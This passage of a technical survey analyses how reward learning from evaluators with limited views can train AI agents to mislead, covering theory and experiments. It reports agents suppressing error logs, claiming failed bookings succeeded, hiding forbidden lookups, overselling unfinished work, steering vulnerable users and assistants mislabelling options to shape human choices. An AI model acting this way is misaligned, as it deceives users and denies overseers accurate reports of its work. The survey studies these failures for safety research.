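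### Blurred views and merged views

A limited view does not always lose information. Suppose a blurry camera makes runs a and b look slightly different, so that the evaluator is 80 per cent sure which one she is watching. If their returns are 4 and −2, the two images have apparent returns of 2.8 and −0.8. If the returns are swapped, so are the apparent returns, and the learner can tell the cases apart. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for evaluators who update by Bayes' rule and initially give every run some chance of occurring. The feedback determines the returns as long as no run's pattern of images is a weighted sum of the patterns of other runs. The learner doesn't need to know which image the evaluator saw.

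Merging runs is worse than blurring them, because if each run leaves exactly one log and some runs share a log, ker B always contains a nonzero function. When k runs share a log, k − 1 numbers remain free. Only the assumption about state rewards, or some other prior knowledge, can remove this ambiguity.

The repair is limited when the evaluator considers only runs that could have produced the log, as she does in both installation examples. The apparent return function G_obs gives the same value to all runs that produce the same log, so averaging over those runs leaves the value unchanged. G_obs therefore fits her feedback exactly as well as G does, and knowing her belief is not enough for the learner to reject the mistaken answer of standard RLHF. It can reject that answer only if G_obs is not a sum of state rewards.

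### Why the NumPy example is solvable and the CUDA example is not

In Example B, where a successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default, G_obs is not such a sum. The evaluator recognises every run except two, which are stopping after Python and installing NumPy quietly. The learner can work out the value of stopping from runs that she does recognise:

1. The agent can try to install NumPy before Python, which always fails visibly. Her choices reveal that this is 1 point worse than stopping immediately.
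2. Because rewards belong to states, a visible failure must also be 1 point worse than stopping once Python is in place.
3. A visible failure at that stage is worth −1, leaving out the reward for Python, so stopping there is worth 0.

If p_default is 0.1, the silent log has an apparent return of 0.5. Stopping contributes nothing to this return, so the value of a quiet success must be 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which resolves the ambiguity.

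In Example A, a successful CUDA installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, her choices are consistent with a reward of 10 for each, but also with −90 for a success with normal logging and 110 for a success with errors suppressed. A learner that inferred the second pair would train the agent to suppress errors. The assumption about state rewards doesn't rule out that pair, because each kind of success is a separate state that appears in no other run.

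Example A also has a gap that comes from a simplification. The learner cannot work out the value of stopping as it did in Example B, because an empty log is ambiguous too. Lang and colleagues make the evaluator equally suspicious of an empty log and a log that mentions only the drivers, so the second log provides no further information about hidden failures. With p_hide at 0.5 and r at 1, stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, but values of −2 for both fit her feedback equally well, and these are the values that standard RLHF learns. If her suspicion were 50 per cent for one log and 20 per cent for the other, the learner would have two different equations and could solve them for the true values.

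### A test with a synthetic evaluator

Lang and colleagues tried the repair on both examples, with r at 1. They changed only how the reward model predicts a choice. It first averages its own returns using the evaluator's belief and then applies the Boltzmann rule. The rest of the procedure follows their simulations of the thresholds. The table gives the policy after the first package, with its true average return in brackets:

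| Setting | Standard learner | Learner that knows the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Suppress errors (3) | Suppress errors (3) | Normal logging (3.5) |
| A, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Normal logging (−2.5) | Stop (1) | Stop (1) |
| B, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Stop (0) | Default logging (2) | Default logging (2) |
| B, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Verbose logging (1.5) | Default logging (2) | Default logging (2) |

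The learner that knew the belief found the best policy in three of the four settings, while the standard learner found it in none. The theory predicts both successes in Example B. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the remaining ambiguity. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, so they attribute the success there to luck. All ten training runs in each setting produced the same policy, which suggests that the luck lay in which compatible reward function their training method tends to find.

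The experiment checks that the method works when everything about the evaluator is known. But in the three settings where knowing the belief helped, the evaluator would rate the better agent lower than the standard one, so a company that tested both agents on the same evaluators would keep the worse one. In the last row, for example, default logging has an apparent average of −0.25, compared with 1.5 for verbose logging.

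### Small errors in the assumed belief

A real learner would know the evaluator's belief only approximately. Theorem 5.4 covers this case, but only if the ambiguity is zero. Suppose the assumed table differs from the true one by at most ρ, and the learner picks the return function G̃ whose apparent returns under the assumed table come closest to the real ones. If ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q(X, Y), where Q(X, Y) = XY(12XY² + 1).

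The bars measure the overall size of a function. Y is the most that the true table can magnify a return function. X is large if some change to the returns would barely affect the apparent returns, which means the belief comes close to leaving an ambiguity. The bound also applies to the error in any policy's average return, so an agent that optimises G̃ loses at most twice the bound.

Example B shows why closeness to ambiguity matters. If p_default is 0.1, the learner calculates the value of a quiet success as 0.5 divided by the probability it assumes, which gives 4.55 for an assumed probability of 0.11 and 3.85 for 0.13. With p at 0.5 and r at 1, default logging beats verbose logging only if a quiet success is worth more than 4, so the agent goes back to verbose logging once the assumed probability exceeds 0.125. If p_default is 0.9, the silent log has an apparent return of 4.5, and the calculated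 value is at least 4.5 whatever probability the learner assumes.

So the error may have to be very small when the evaluator assigns a low probability to what actually happened. If she assigned zero probability to a quiet success, her feedback would contain no information about its value.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down the table B for a realistic task. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré therefore replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. A trajectory's return is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. Her feedback weights each feature the same way, but uses the strengths she perceives, which may be wrong. The main analysis assumes she can give each observation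 a numerical score.

In this model, an evaluator can see everything and still be mistaken. In one example, she reads code but misses a vulnerability. If that is the only vulnerability in the code she judges, her feedback does not depend on how much she dislikes vulnerabilities. The learner could even infer that she likes them.

Adding a second program whose vulnerability the evaluator notices solves the problem, even though she still misses the one in the first. Suppose she values valid code at 2 and a vulnerability at −5. She scores the first program at 2 and the second at −3. A learner that knows what she noticed can attribute the whole 5-point gap to the vulnerability, whereas one that ignored her mistake would have two programs with identical features and different scores, and might average the scores.

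Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the return function if the true feature strengths of every possible run are a weighted sum of the strengths the evaluator perceived in the things she judged (their Theorem 2.11). A few judgements can be enough. In another of their examples, a child scores four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4, and these scores determine how much she likes each of four features: 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness, −1 for moral lessons and −2 for rule-breaking. The learner can then predict how much she will like any other story, as long as it can measure the features and no others matter to her.

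Prior knowledge about values can replace some of the feedback. In the paper's example, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below, so she cannot tell an arrangement from its upside-down mirror image. Without further assumptions, the learner cannot rule out a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, because the two cancel out in her feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the learner can assume that she doesn't care about the orientation of the scene and that only pressing can earn a reward.

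All of this still requires a correct list of the evaluator's features, which nobody has. Lang and Forré therefore show that a richer model can replace the true one if it "covers" the true model, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and feedback the true model allows. If the covering model has no ambiguity, a learner that uses it recovers the true returns (Theorem 3.2). But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and richer models usually need more feedback.

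The paper proposes building such a model from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on broad data. The foundation model's internal representations would supply features of both the full run and what the evaluator saw. Training would fit values to the features of what she saw, then apply those values to the features of the full run. The hope that this would cover her beliefs comes from interpretability research, which uses linear maps to turn a language model's internal representations into concepts that people understand. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper does not test it.

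The difficulty is that the foundation model would have to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes as well as her concepts, even where it could make a better guess itself. Suppose she never suspects hidden errors, so she gives a rating of 1, the value of stopping, to a log that mentions only the graphics drivers. A more experienced system might infer from the same log that the agent probably hid a failure. If the learner attributed that inference to her, it would conclude that she is happy with hidden failures.

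### Learning the belief, looking closer or asking the agent

In general, a learner cannot infer both the evaluator's beliefs and her values from her comparisons alone. In Example B, an apparent return of 0.5 for the silent log could mean that she values a quiet success at 5 and gives it a 10 per cent chance, or that she values it at 1 and gives it a 50 per cent chance. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work by Mindermann and Armstrong showing that one cannot learn both how people choose and what they value from their choices without further assumptions.

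If the evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule, one can calculate her belief from how the environment works and how often she expects agents to behave in each possible way. But someone has to specify these expectations, which differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues also suggest learning a model that predicts her belief from what she sees. The obvious training data would be her answers to questions such as "How likely is it that the agent installed NumPy?" Collecting such answers seems feasible for a single installation but much harder for a log with thousands of lines, because she may have no opinion about most of what could have happened.

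Observing some runs in full avoids the need for a perfect belief model. In the three-run example, an evaluator who watched run a in full would learn that it is worth 4, so run b would have to be worth −2 to bring the average to 1. In Example A, full observations of one hidden failure and one success with errors suppressed would be enough. Lang and colleagues point to research by Mallen and Belrose on how to balance a few judgements that are hard to obtain against many that are easy to obtain. But the number of full observations needed grows with the number of runs that share a log, unless the runs have features in common. The developer also has to choose which runs to inspect, and may not suspect the most important ones.

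The evaluator could also question the agent about what happened, then judge runs almost as if she had seen them. This is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Lang and colleagues described as unsolved in 2024. Solving it would require finding out what a neural network represents about the world and translating that into terms she understands. If the agent answered in words and she rated its answers, those answers would become part of what she sees, and training could reward reassuring answers for the same reason that it rewards silent logs.

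Lang and colleagues also mention learning methods that act cautiously when several return functions fit. To be useful, such caution needs some limit on how extreme the evaluator's values might be. In the three-run example, a cautious agent would sensibly choose run c, the only one with a known return. In Example A, however, the only runs with known returns are visible failures. With no such limit, an agent that maximised its worst possible return would therefore try to install CUDA without the drivers and fail, for a certain return of −5.

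### When a helpful assistant hides something

An agent trained on apparent returns hides failures because it gains from the evaluator's mistakes. Emmons and colleagues study whether an agent still hides information when it shares the evaluator's goal. They use assistance games, where a human and an AI assistant have the same reward function but only the human knows it at the start. They define an assistant as interfering with the human's observations if it picks an action that gives the human less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

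In Emmons and colleagues' version of the CUDA installation, logging is off by default, and the human decides afterwards whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, and the installation succeeds half the time. Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant has no private information, some best pair of strategies involves no interference with what the human observes.

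An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may have a reason to interfere with what the human sees. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If six are available and two work, a random choice from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the other four, any version she picks from the list will work, even if she doesn't know the list was edited.

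This reason disappears if the assistant can send her messages, because it can show the full list and say which versions to avoid. The proof assumes that messages take no effort and that she understands them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can write to people. The result also depends on how interference is defined. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the short list tells her more than the full one. When interference is judged by what she can learn given the assistant's whole policy, rather than by each action separately, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves no interference.

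The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, she chooses between two computers on a cluster. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. If both computers are of the ordinary type, her choice reveals only her brand preference. The assistant could mislabel one of them as a graphics machine, watch which one she picks, and use what it learns when it later schedules jobs for her. This is harder to accept than a shortened list, because if she believes the label, she is wrong about what she is choosing.

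Letting the assistant send messages doesn't remove this incentive, because she has the information the assistant lacks. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences. In theory, it would also disappear if she used her choice of computer as a code for them, but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. If the two can communicate freely with each other, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves no interference, even if she takes everything she sees at face value.

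Human error can be a reason to withhold information even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose a command has two flags. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the human the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better flag. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, then with the manual she picks the better flag 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4 and picks it 98 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.93.

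The gain is small, but Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is a game in which the best assistant interferes for this reason. If the human always picked the option she expected to be better, she would get 4 with either document, so the assistant would gain nothing by withholding the manual.

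## Language models trained on feedback from evaluators who see or check too little

In their simulations of the installation examples, Lang and colleagues knew exactly what the evaluator believed. Researchers who experiment on language models seldom know this, though they can usually measure something close to the apparent return, such as a rating, and something close to the true return, such as the share of correct answers. The evaluator may also make mistakes because she lacks time or skill, even if she can see everything.

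### Judges with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early test with human judges. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model fitted either to human judgements of such arguments or to general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest. A pilot study had found that human judges also rely on two or three simple tests.

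The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges assessed outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judgements:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
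|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two-test reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, approval is the average apparent return and correctness is the average true return. Overestimation error is then the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected. Their sum is the judges' error rate, and overestimation minus underestimation equals approval minus correctness. Assuming correctness stayed the same, overestimation rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points in the three rows, while underestimation changed by about +5, −1 and 0. Nearly all the extra approval therefore came from wrong outputs.

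The definition of deceptive inflation also requires comparison with a better policy. Wen and colleagues trained more models on correctness itself and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models were right more often, but approval and the share of wrong answers approved rose much less. This fits deceptive inflation, although the comparison is with a better policy rather than an optimal one.

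The judges also rated their confidence that each output was correct. If a correct output has a return of 1 and an incorrect one a return of 0, an honest rating would equal the apparent return. But the payment scheme for programs gave judges a reason to exaggerate. A judge who was completely unsure would earn 5 dollars on average by claiming certainty, 3 dollars by claiming 75 per cent confidence and 2 dollars by admitting she was unsure. The researchers warn against treating the ratings as probabilities, so the experiment doesn't reliably measure what the judges believed.

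The study also didn't restrict what the judges could see. They had the whole passage, or could run the program on any input. They lacked time and skill, which the theory doesn't model precisely. Only the two-test reward resembles a restricted view, since it ignored every other test during training. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the tests the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

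### Customers who cannot check the product

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, isolated the effect of limited observation by changing what the evaluator sees during training while keeping the task the same. They trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot knows the features of all three televisions on offer, but the customer has to ask about them. Another language model plays the customer, decides what to buy and compares the service of two shops. In ordinary RLHF, it gives this feedback straight after the conversation, whereas in hindsight simulation it first learns whether the product it bought meets its requirement.

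A customer's true utility is −1 if she buys an unsuitable product and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. After training on immediate feedback, one chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. After training on hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. The gap between rating and utility shrank from 1.68 to 0.23, but these gaps are hard to interpret because satisfaction and utility have no natural common unit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends reporting the proxy and the true reward separately for this reason.

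The researchers also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, each of whom dealt with one chatbot in one of ten scenarios. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Chatbot's training | Rating before | Rating after | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
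| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first rating corresponds to the apparent return. The fall of 1.09 points in the first row is a rough measure of overestimation, judged by the customers' own standard. Few other studies provide such a measure. It is incomplete because people who bought nothing received no new information. Nobody asked the participants how likely they thought the product was to be suitable, so their beliefs are unknown. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have had almost no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

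Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem, in which customers mispredict the consequences of a decision, from the one Lang and colleagues study, in which the evaluator's utility doesn't extend beyond the interaction. The distinction matters less in this experiment, because whether a television has 8K resolution is already a fact when the customer gives her rating, and she cannot see it. The results are therefore good evidence that limited sight, rather than limited time or skill, can produce misleading behaviour. The main weakness is that people took no part in the training, although in all ten scenarios of a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as most human participants.

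One failure by a chatbot trained with hindsight also fits the theory well. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost 950 dollars and B cost 770 dollars. The chatbot told the customer that only option A was suitable, so she bought it. Hindsight would have revealed that option A met her requirement, but nothing about option B. Training therefore gave the chatbot no incentive to mislead her about the product she would inspect, but could still reward misleading her about the others. One conversation cannot show how common such failures are.

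### A failed booking and a forbidden lookup

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a task that closely resembles the hidden installation error. A language model assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event for a user. The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Another language model plays the user and tends to give poor ratings when the assistant mentions the error.

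The assistant had already received safety training and at first behaved almost entirely properly. After a few rounds of training on the simulated ratings, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on the user's plans, or carry on as if it had never tried to book. Because the assistant describes its own work, the experiment extends the basic mechanism to a case that Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover.

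The ratings correspond to the apparent return. The researchers had another model label how often the assistant lied or avoided the subject, which is evidence of overestimation but doesn't measure the true return. They also didn't measure what the simulated users believed. Most importantly, no group of users could see the failed booking. The experiment therefore shows that training can reward hiding a failure, but not how much of the behaviour would disappear if users could see more.

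Williams and colleagues also found that a model can learn to target vulnerable users even if they make up only 2 per cent of the population. This happened in conversations resembling therapy, where some users reward the assistant for encouraging harmful habits. Those users can read everything the assistant writes, so the problem is poor judgement, whereas in the booking task no user can see the error.

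Li and colleagues dispense with the human evaluator. In one of their tasks, a model searches for answers to factual questions and also has access to a source of correct answers that it is not allowed to use. They trained three models with a reward for task success that took no account of how they found the answers:

| Model | Forbidden lookups, before → after | Correct without a forbidden lookup, before → after |
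|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% → 99.7% | 15.8% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% → 99.9% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% → 100.0% | 33.2% → 0.0% |

The training reward is the apparent return, and success without a forbidden lookup is close to the true return. The reward is a fixed rule, so there is no belief to measure. The problem comes from what the rule leaves out, not from a lack of time or skill. Most of the models' answers didn't conceal the lookup, but the share that presented a forbidden result as the product of an ordinary search rose from almost none to between 5 and 15 per cent.

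The figures Li and colleagues report don't support their claim that training for task success pushed deception to nearly 100 per cent in all their tasks. In a role-playing task where the agent could admit or hide a mistake, deception rose from 88 to 93 per cent for Gemma but fell from 81 to 77 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and from 69 to 31 per cent for the larger one. Rewarding appearances reinforces deception only if the deceptive behaviour scores better than the honest behaviour the model can find.

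### Changing only what a judge sees

Language models now do much of the judging, so researchers can easily give the same judge the same work with more or less information. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and an automatic procedure created 300 faulty ones by inserting one fault into each. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left the final reply unchanged.

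A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because its inputs were identical in both cases and it could not tell them apart. For the same reason, the evaluator could not tell a hidden installation failure from no attempt at all. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of the hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

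Seeing more accounted for only part of the improvement. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it flagged runs with hidden faults 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct runs. The gap was 100 points when it was told to check each step. Both the full-view judge and the reply-only judge usually missed invented promises in the reply, though both could see them. A smaller model that saw every step flagged all the correct runs too. A judge can therefore make errors in the same task because it sees too little, checks carelessly or lacks skill.

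The judges also stated their confidence, so the study comes closer to measuring belief than most do. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 25 percentage points for the judge that saw only the reply and 3 points for the same model when it checked every step. The stated confidence concerns only whether a run contains a fault, not everything that might have happened. Mohammadi trained no agent on the verdicts, so the experiment shows which mistakes a judge would make but not whether an agent would learn to exploit them.

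Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared the effects of limited information and limited ability more directly. They tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a benchmark for checking factual claims. The judges' balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it.

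They also let a system revise its answers in response to a judge's reports. On a test of following instructions, the original answers met 84 per cent of the requirements. This fell to 70 per cent after revisions based on reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions. Answers revised without a report met 87 per cent, and those revised with an accurate list of faults met 90 per cent.

These percentages measure true return, because a program checked the requirements. They don't include the judge's rating of the revised answers, so they can't show whether apparent return rose. Hiding the whole task from the judge is harsher than most real restrictions, but the loss was nearly as large in an exploratory test where the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements. The work comes from a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers wrote down and tested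 met their numerical targets.

### Agents that oversell unfinished work

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes something similar outside the laboratory. It is one researcher's account of using AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, not a controlled test. On large tasks with vague specifications, the agents often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They tended to skip difficult parts when the omission was hard to notice. Their reports listed completed work at length and mentioned gaps briefly or not at all.

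The essay suggests that training rewarded this behaviour because graders could not easily check the work, which would make it deceptive inflation. But the researcher measured neither apparent nor true return, and couldn't compare these agents with versions trained under better checking. Some failures may also reflect limited ability. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, the agents typically admitted at once that they had not, so asking is an easy check, at least for these models.

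The researcher also warned that he had given the agents unusually hard tasks and let them run for a long time without supervision. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but expected it to persist on work that even experts find hard to check.

### Overjustification and neglected attributes

These experiments all test overjustification less directly than they test inflation. A direct test would need an agent that can either do good work quietly or give up some of the work's value to make it more visible. Researchers would need to measure both the true loss of value and how far the evaluator underestimated the quiet work. The long reports in the Redwood Research essay resemble verbose logging, but the agent used them to cover gaps rather than to correct an underestimate.

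The closest evidence concerns a judge that lacks knowledge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used language models to grade another model's answers during its training. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to answer 98 per cent of new questions of this kind. To check the cause, the researchers changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, which raised refusals from 5 to 90 per cent. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rates did not show this loss.

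By refusing, the model avoids giving correct answers that the judge would undervalue. This reduces both underestimation and true return, which fits the definition of overjustification if the reference is a model trained with the correct answers. The judge is no better informed, so the case resembles the agent that stopped after installing Python rather than the one that filled its log to prove it had installed NumPy. Kumar and colleagues found another harm from underestimation, tracing the damage in their revision experiment to incorrect complaints. They didn't test whether the revised answers looked better to the judge.

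The theorem on unmeasured attributes has even less direct support from these studies. The closest evidence comes from the forbidden lookups, where the reward ignored compliance with the rules and compliance fell from almost 100 per cent to almost zero. However, compliance is a single attribute that is either present or absent on each question, and breaking the rule opened a shortcut instead of freeing resources for other attributes.

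Wen and colleagues found a milder change. Their reward for programs did not include readability, and after training the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Readability got worse, but nothing suggests that it reached its minimum. To test the theorem properly, researchers would have to measure several attributes that compete for something limited, such as the length of an answer, and reward only some of them. They could then increase the optimisation and see whether the unrewarded attributes keep falling to their minimum.

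## Both models in one example, and the assumption behind each result

An evaluator who cannot see an attribute may reward an agent as if that attribute did not exist. Lang and colleagues mention this link between the two models only in passing. The following illustration, which comes from neither paper, adds an observer to the earlier example with two attributes and exponential utility.

### An observer who sees one attribute

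True utility is −e^(−s1) − e^(−s2), where the attributes s1 and s2 sum to at most 2 and neither can fall below −3. The best state is (1, 1). Suppose each of the agent's policies leads to one final state, and the return of a run is the true utility of that state.

The evaluator judges runs by true utility, so her standard is complete. But she sees only s1 and always assumes that s2 is 0. The apparent return of a run is therefore

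−e^(−s1) − 1.

This function is continuous, rises with s1 and does not depend on s2, so it is a subset proxy. Standard RLHF infers this incomplete objective from the evaluator's choices, even though nobody wrote it for the agent. By Theorem 1 of the attribute model, an agent that maximises this function pushes s2 to its lower bound and ends at (5, −3).

| | Best state (1, 1) | Agent's final state (5, −3) |
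|---|---|---|
| Apparent return | −1.37 | −1.01 |
| True return | −0.74 | −20.09 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 19.09 |
| Underestimation error | 0.63 | 0 |

With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the disastrous outcome about 59 per cent of the time. If she saw both attributes, she would prefer it about four times in a billion.

Relative to the policy that leads to (1, 1), the agent shows deceptive inflation, because the overestimation error and the apparent return are both higher. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the underestimation error and the true return are both lower. Calling this overjustification is as awkward as it was for the agent that stopped after installing Python, because the evaluator is no better informed.

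Her belief is impossible once s1 exceeds 2. When s1 is 5, for example, s2 cannot be 0, because the two would add up to more than 2. Lang and colleagues allow any belief over possible trajectories, so their model does not cover this evaluator in such cases. Both labels still apply, because their definitions only compare apparent and true returns. But an evaluator who noticed the contradiction would train a different agent.

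### What she infers about the unseen attribute

Suppose instead that the evaluator knows the constraint and assumes that the agent uses all the resources. When she sees s1, she infers that s2 = 2 − s1. The apparent return now equals the true return in every state that uses all the resources. A run with s1 = 5 looks as bad as it is, and the apparent return is highest at s1 = 1. The agent therefore chooses (1, 1), even though the evaluator still cannot see s2.

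The apparent return still depends only on s1. Theorem 1 no longer applies because it requires the proxy to keep rising as any attribute it includes rises, and this proxy falls once s1 passes 1.

Other beliefs lead to other agents. The following table assumes that the agent wastes nothing:

| What she infers about s2 | Final state | Apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | (5, −3) | −1.01 | −20.09 |
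| Always −3 | (5, −3) | −20.09 | −20.09 |
| 0 if that is possible, otherwise 2 − s1 | (2, 0) | −1.14 | −1.14 |
| 2 − s1 | (1, 1) | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 3 − s1 | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.45 | −0.83 |
| 10 − s1 | (5, −3) | −0.01 | −20.09 |

The second row shows that pessimism alone does not protect the evaluator. An evaluator who always expects the worst value of s2 subtracts the same 20.09 from every run, so she ranks the runs in the same order as the optimist and gets the same agent. Her belief about that agent is correct. Relative to (1, 1), the agent shows only overjustification, because she overestimates neither outcome.

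The same thing happens with any belief about the unseen attributes that doesn't change with what she sees. Her apparent return is then true utility averaged over fixed guesses, which still rises with every attribute she can see. To avoid the disaster in this example, she has to expect less of s2 when she sees more of s1. The third evaluator does this only when the constraint forces her to, which is enough. The last two evaluators expect the right tradeoff but overestimate the total resources. Believing that there are 3 units instead of 2 lowers true utility by only 0.09, while believing that there are 10 gives (5, −3) again.

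So the harm depends both on the attribute being unseen and on what the evaluator infers about it. Even good inference doesn't rule out harm. If she infers that s2 = 2 − s1, the states (1, 1) and (1, −3) look identical to her, so standard RLHF is indifferent between them, although the second has a true utility of −20.45. To get (1, 1), we have to assume that the agent doesn't reduce s2 when it gains nothing by doing so.

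A learner that knows her belief might break this tie. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* models a return as a weighted sum of features. Let the features be −e^(−s1) and −e^(−s2), and suppose the learner can measure both but doesn't know their weights. If she infers that s2 = 2 − s1, both features vary with what she sees, so the learner can work out both weights from her comparisons and then tell that (1, −3) is terrible.

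If she always assumes that s2 is 0, the second feature adds the same amount to every run and cancels out of her comparisons. Numerical scores would still reveal its weight. She would give a run with s1 = 0 a score of −2 and a run with s1 = 1 a score of −1.37. The learner could infer from the difference that the first weight is 1, and from the remaining −1 in each score that the second weight is also 1. This works only if her scores have a fixed zero. Otherwise, the learner could not distinguish the second weight from a habit of scoring every run low.

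### What each result assumes

The next table lists the main assumptions behind the results in both models. A dash means the result has no condition of that kind.

| Result | Objective | Scarcity | Lower bounds | Evaluator's belief | Data | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: unmeasured attributes end at their lower bounds | Proxy omits an attribute and rises with the rest | All attributes compete for resources | Finite for unmeasured attributes | – | – | Complete, and the state converges |
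| Theorem 2, same paper: true utility ends at or below a chosen level | As above, with compactness | As above | Low enough for one unmeasured attribute | – | – | Complete |
| Minimal Balance, Neth: the final state is not the best | As for Theorem 1, and every best state keeps some unmeasured attribute above its bound | As above | Part of the condition | – | – | Complete, and the state converges |
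| Actual Balance, Neth: the final state is worse than the start | As for Theorem 1, and the start beats every state with a certain unmeasured attribute at its bound | As above | Part of the condition | – | – | Complete, and the state converges |
| Theorem 6.1, Cross and colleagues: some tradeoff proxy leads to utility η or lower | Proxy rises with every attribute | Frontier has a point worth η or less | Feasible set is bounded | – | – | Unlimited |
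| Information bound, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*: average true reward misses a safety threshold | Proxy contains too little information; true rewards are independent | – | Rewards lie between −1 and 1 | – | Counted in bits | Complete, with full knowledge of the environment |
| Theorem 4.5, Lang and colleagues: a suboptimal policy shows at least one of two failures | Evaluator's standard is correct | – | – | Depends only on what she sees; observations are deterministic | Unlimited comparisons | Policy maximises apparent return |
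| Proposition D.1, same paper: apparent and true averages agree | As above | – | – | Bayesian, with knowledge of the policy and environment | – | – |
| Theorem 5.2, same paper: feedback determines returns up to the ambiguity | Returns are sums of state rewards | – | – | Learner knows it exactly | Unlimited comparisons | – |
| Theorem 5.4, same paper: small errors about her belief do limited damage | As above, with no ambiguity | – | – | Learner knows it almost exactly | Unlimited comparisons | – |

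Theorem 4.5 also relies on the Boltzmann rule and on a reward model that can represent any apparent return.

The effect of removing an assumption depends on the model. Unless otherwise noted, the examples below use the two attributes and, for feedback, the evaluator who always assumes that s2 is 0.

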